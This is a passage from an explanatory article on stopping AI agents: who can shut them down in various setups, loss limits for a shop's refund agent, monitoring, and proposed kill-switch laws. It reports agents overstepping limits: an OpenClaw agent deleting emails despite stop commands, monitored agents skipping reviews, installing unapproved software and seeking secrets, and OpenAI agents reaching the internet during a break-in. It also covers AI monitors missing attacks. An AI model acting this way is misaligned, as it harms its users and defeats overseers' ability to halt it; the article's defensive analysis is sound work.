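| Rented cloud | Shop or cloud company | Shop or cloud company | Shop or payment service | Shop or cloud company | Cloud company |
| Own servers | Shop | Shop | Shop or payment service | Shop or its internet company | Shop |
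| Own device | Whoever is logged in to the device | Whoever is logged in, and the provider if the model is hosted | Account owner, from any device, or payment service | Whoever has the device | Whoever has the device |
| Air-gapped network | Staff inside | Staff inside | Staff inside | Staff inside, who can separate machines from one another | Staff inside |
| Model built into a machine | Someone at the machine, or its control unit | Someone at the machine, or its control unit | Owner or maker, if the machine uses online accounts | Owner or maker | Someone at the machine |

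With a hosted model, both the shop and the provider can stop the agent. The provider can close the shop's account at three in the morning, perhaps after seeing the same hidden instruction in other customers' emails. It can also withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The maker of an open-weight model can't shut off a copy that someone has already downloaded. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the model's Chinese maker had no way to stop it.

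If the shop runs the model itself, it can shut down everything in its own building, but it may not be able to stop copies elsewhere. An employee may have put a second copy of the agent on a laptop, or the agent may have started one on a rented machine. To stop those copies, the shop has to know about them or cancel a credential they all use.

Nobody outside an air-gapped network can stop an agent inside it, so someone who is allowed to stop it has to be on site whenever it runs. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The same schedule seems sensible for the shop.

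Cutting the power can itself be dangerous if the machine is an aircraft in flight.

Many organisations couldn't use these options quickly. IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, had forecast 60%. It benefits from alarming figures, but it had no obvious reason to make its own forecast look wrong.

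As with the cap on refunds, the agent must not be able to undo the cut, so the employee who stops it should use a login that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine.

### A stop command that didn't stop the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence division, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting her emails. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, she watched this happen but couldn't stop it from her phone, and had to run to her computer.

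The AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue* says that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, and that when the software compressed the earlier part of the conversation, the agent lost her instruction to ask first. She stopped it on the Mac mini, the desktop computer it ran on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the database entry describes only an attempt to delete them.

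Yue's stop commands were requests that depended on the agent's cooperation. A message typed to an agent becomes more text for the model, which may receive it late or give it too little weight while the harness goes on carrying out tool calls. The agent ran locally, and it isn't clear where the model ran, but neither location explains why the commands failed.

Running the agent locally made it harder to stop, because her only certain way was to reach the computer. If she had been in another city, the agent would have kept going until it ran out of emails, unless she could cut off its access from her phone. That might have been possible, since mail services commonly let users disconnect an application from their account, and if the model was hosted, she could have cancelled its access with the provider. Both options take a minute or two to find, and the agent would have kept removing emails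 in the meantime. A shop owner whose agent runs on a computer in the locked shop should therefore set up at least one way to cut it off remotely in advance and test it from home.

### Instructions the agent has already sent

Suppose an employee ends the refund agent's process a minute after the agent sends four refund requests to the payment service. The service has already accepted the requests and doesn't check whether the program that sent them is still running, so the customers get their money.

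Other instructions can wait much longer. The agent may have asked the warehouse to send a replacement kettle, and the request will sit in a queue until staff arrive. A hijacked agent may have created a mailbox rule that forwards every new email to a stranger, and the mail server will follow that rule for months. If the agent has handed work to a second agent, the second will keep working.

The NCSC's advice deals with part of this. In words Turner quotes, the NCSC tells organisations "You should always be able to 'pull the plug'", and it warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. It says operators should also be able to quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the model. Scripts the agent started keep running after its process ends or the model is cut off, but cutting off the model also prevents other copies of the agent from making new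 decisions. Closing the network stops both scripts and copies from contacting anything outside.

None of the three cuts cancels the four refunds, because those are now at the payment service. The shop has to cancel them there, which is easier if its software recorded every request before sending it. Holding refunds until the evening helps even more, because an employee who stops the agent at three in the morning can then cancel all of that night's refunds. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly* recommends building in a way to reverse an agent's actions as well as a way to stop it, and keeping backups on disconnected drives. Such backups would have spared Yue most of her trouble.

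The order of the steps matters. If the employee works from home and disconnects the shop server from the network first, she may lose her own connection to it and be unable to end the process. She should cancel the payment key and the pending refunds from her own computer before she isolates the server. Before anyone restarts the agent, the shop also has to check which actions finished, or the agent may refund the same kettles again.

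### Forty minutes to notice and five to act

The largest loss before a switch takes effect is

size × rate × (time to notice + time to act)

unless a running total stops the agent sooner. The shop's European branch allows refunds of up to 200 euros, 30 times an hour, so it can lose 100 euros a minute. If an employee needs 40 minutes to notice a problem and 5 to cancel the key, the agent can pay out 4,500 euros. But the branch's daily total of 1,500 euros stops it after 15 minutes, which is 25 minutes before the employee notices anything.

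| Time to notice | Time to act | Largest loss without a daily total | Largest loss with a daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0 | 48,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
| 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 4,500 euros | 1,500 euros |
| 40 minutes | 0 | 4,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,500 euros | 1,500 euros |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros |

Without a daily limit on refunds, noticing the problem sooner would save thousands of euros here, while a faster off switch would save at most 500. The branch normally refunds about 760 euros a day, so it could have the payment service send an alert when refunds pass 500 euros within an hour. If refunds went out at the full rate, the alert would come after five minutes. If software then suspended the key automatically, the loss would stop at about 500 euros.

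An agent's bad actions are hard to notice because they often look like ordinary work. In *Cyber security*, Miller reports that when his company, HelmGuard, started monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software, all 50 to 100 steps into a task. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences blocked it.

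Some companies use a second AI system as the monitor. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Someone attacking a shop would probably be less skilled than the test's designers, but a shop's monitor would probably be weaker too.

OpenAI has tried to shorten its response time. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face incident, an AI monitor has alerted staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In June, on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue, so the new rule makes pausing the default. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is easier to claim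 now that the company knows what to look for. At the branch's full rate, an agent could issue 3,000 euros of refunds in 30 minutes, so the daily total would still stop it first.

During the first quarter of an hour, then, the limits determine how much the shop can lose. After that, the switch matters more. The daily total resets each day, so a thief could take 1,500 euros a day until the branch reached its monthly limit of 30,000. An employee who cancels the key the next morning prevents most of that loss, though she is too late to prevent the first night's.

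The switch also matters when there is no numerical limit on the harm. If the agent starts telling customers that kettles with damaged cables are safe, each reply adds to the danger until someone stops the agent, so a faster switch prevents more of these replies. The allowlist has to prevent a payment key from leaking, because the leak would be complete before anyone could react.

The switch is the fallback when a limit fails. Knight had a $2 million limit that it had never connected to its trading software. It lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting the system after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million instead of more than $460 million.

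### Shutdown laws and models on private servers

The July incidents prompted several proposals for mandatory kill switches. Most target the companies that host models, so they would have little effect on a model that a shop runs itself.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who would have to act | Would it cover a model on the shop's own server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Introduced in July, not law | Large companies that host models for others | No |
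| AI Emergency Button Act, United States | Introduced in September, not law | Companies that develop frontier models | Probably not |
| Kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, United Kingdom | Rejected by the government in September | Data-centre operators, in an earlier version | Only if the server is in a data centre |
| California's recommendations | Published in November, not law | Depends on the eventual law | Depends on the eventual law |
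| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but not yet in application | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, if the system is high-risk |

The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company would have to comply only if it operates such a system, offers it to outside users through an API or hosted service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A shop that runs downloaded weights to answer its customers' emails might meet the first condition, but not the other two. A developer that hosts a model and also releases its weights could stop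 its own service, but not the shop's copy.

The bill would require covered companies to be able to block accounts, restrict access, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

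The bill's emergency provisions generally apply to behaviour outside controlled testing, so they would not have covered the incident that inspired the bill. Another of the bill's triggers is a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If such a system copied itself to someone else's machine, a company ordered to shut it down could shut down only the original.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, says he thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. He seems right about speed when an attack takes minutes, since officials have to establish that an incident has happened and consult two other departments. His argument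 is weaker for incidents that last weeks. For example, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package service in May and did so again in July.

Congress also has bills called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate one in the House on 24 September. IT Pro describes the wider push for a kill switch as an effort to make frontier developers cut off access to their tools. A developer cannot cut off access to weights that somebody else holds.

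California's plans are at an earlier stage. On 18 November the state published recommendations that call for state baseline safety standards, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* by Bureau of AI, which publishes advice on AI risk management. Bureau of AI counts these among three state and federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, and noted on 23 November that none was law. It objects that the proposals don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. Whether such a power could apply to private servers would depend on whether the final law covered developers or everyone who runs a model.

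A proposal by British MPs came closest to a way of shutting down copies of a model that other people run. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would have let the government close data centres as well as AI systems, and would have required data-centre operators to install the necessary equipment and rehearse using it. Because these duties fell on the operators, they would have covered an open-weight model on a rented rack in a London data centre, but probably not one on a computer in a shop's back room.

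Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in September that members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency powers, and TechRadar names Lord Clement-Jones as the proposer of their amendment. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government rejected the amendment because blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available abroad or others developed one there. This is a good objection to relying on the switch for protection against foreign attackers, but a weaker one to using it to stop a misbehaving system that runs in Britain, which was part of what Sobel's supporters wanted.

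The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause may therefore reach further than the rejected amendment, but it is a power to gather information after an agent has escaped its owner's control. MPs debated the bill in late November. Miller recounts that when one MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

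Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. TechRadar's opinion piece claims that EU regulation contains no red button, but it considers only Article 55, which concerns the most powerful general-purpose models. The Article 14 duty covers the system and its use, so it applies whether the model runs in a provider's data centre or on the customer's own server. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a hospital's triage agent might.

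An amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Could a central switch cause an outage?

A switch that stops a model for everyone also stops all the work that depends on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told IT Pro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, companies' workflows could break down overnight, and that a switch used too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more exposed, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. A central switch would also be an attractive target, since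 anyone who gained control of it could cause an outage.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials could start by restricting one capability or reducing computing power, and developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that such rules could even reduce disruption, since the export order behind it included no such steps and led developers to shut down both models completely.

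Businesses can also prepare. Guccione and Barlet recommend listing which processes depend on which model, keeping a fallback for the important ones, and not relying on one provider. The shop could connect its agent to a second provider or have employees answer refund emails for a few days. A hospital or a power company could tolerate far less delay, so the objection remains strong for them unless someone has tested the backup.

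A shop with its own copy of an open-weight model would be safe from such an outage, for the same reason that a central order couldn't stop its agent. A 2024 proposal from the think tank CNAS would build central control into the chips, which would need a valid authorisation to run. Withdrawing it could stop a model even on a private server. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against determined tampering, and that the countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. A mistake would also do more harm, because wrongly withdrawing an authorisation would stop every program that depended on the chip.
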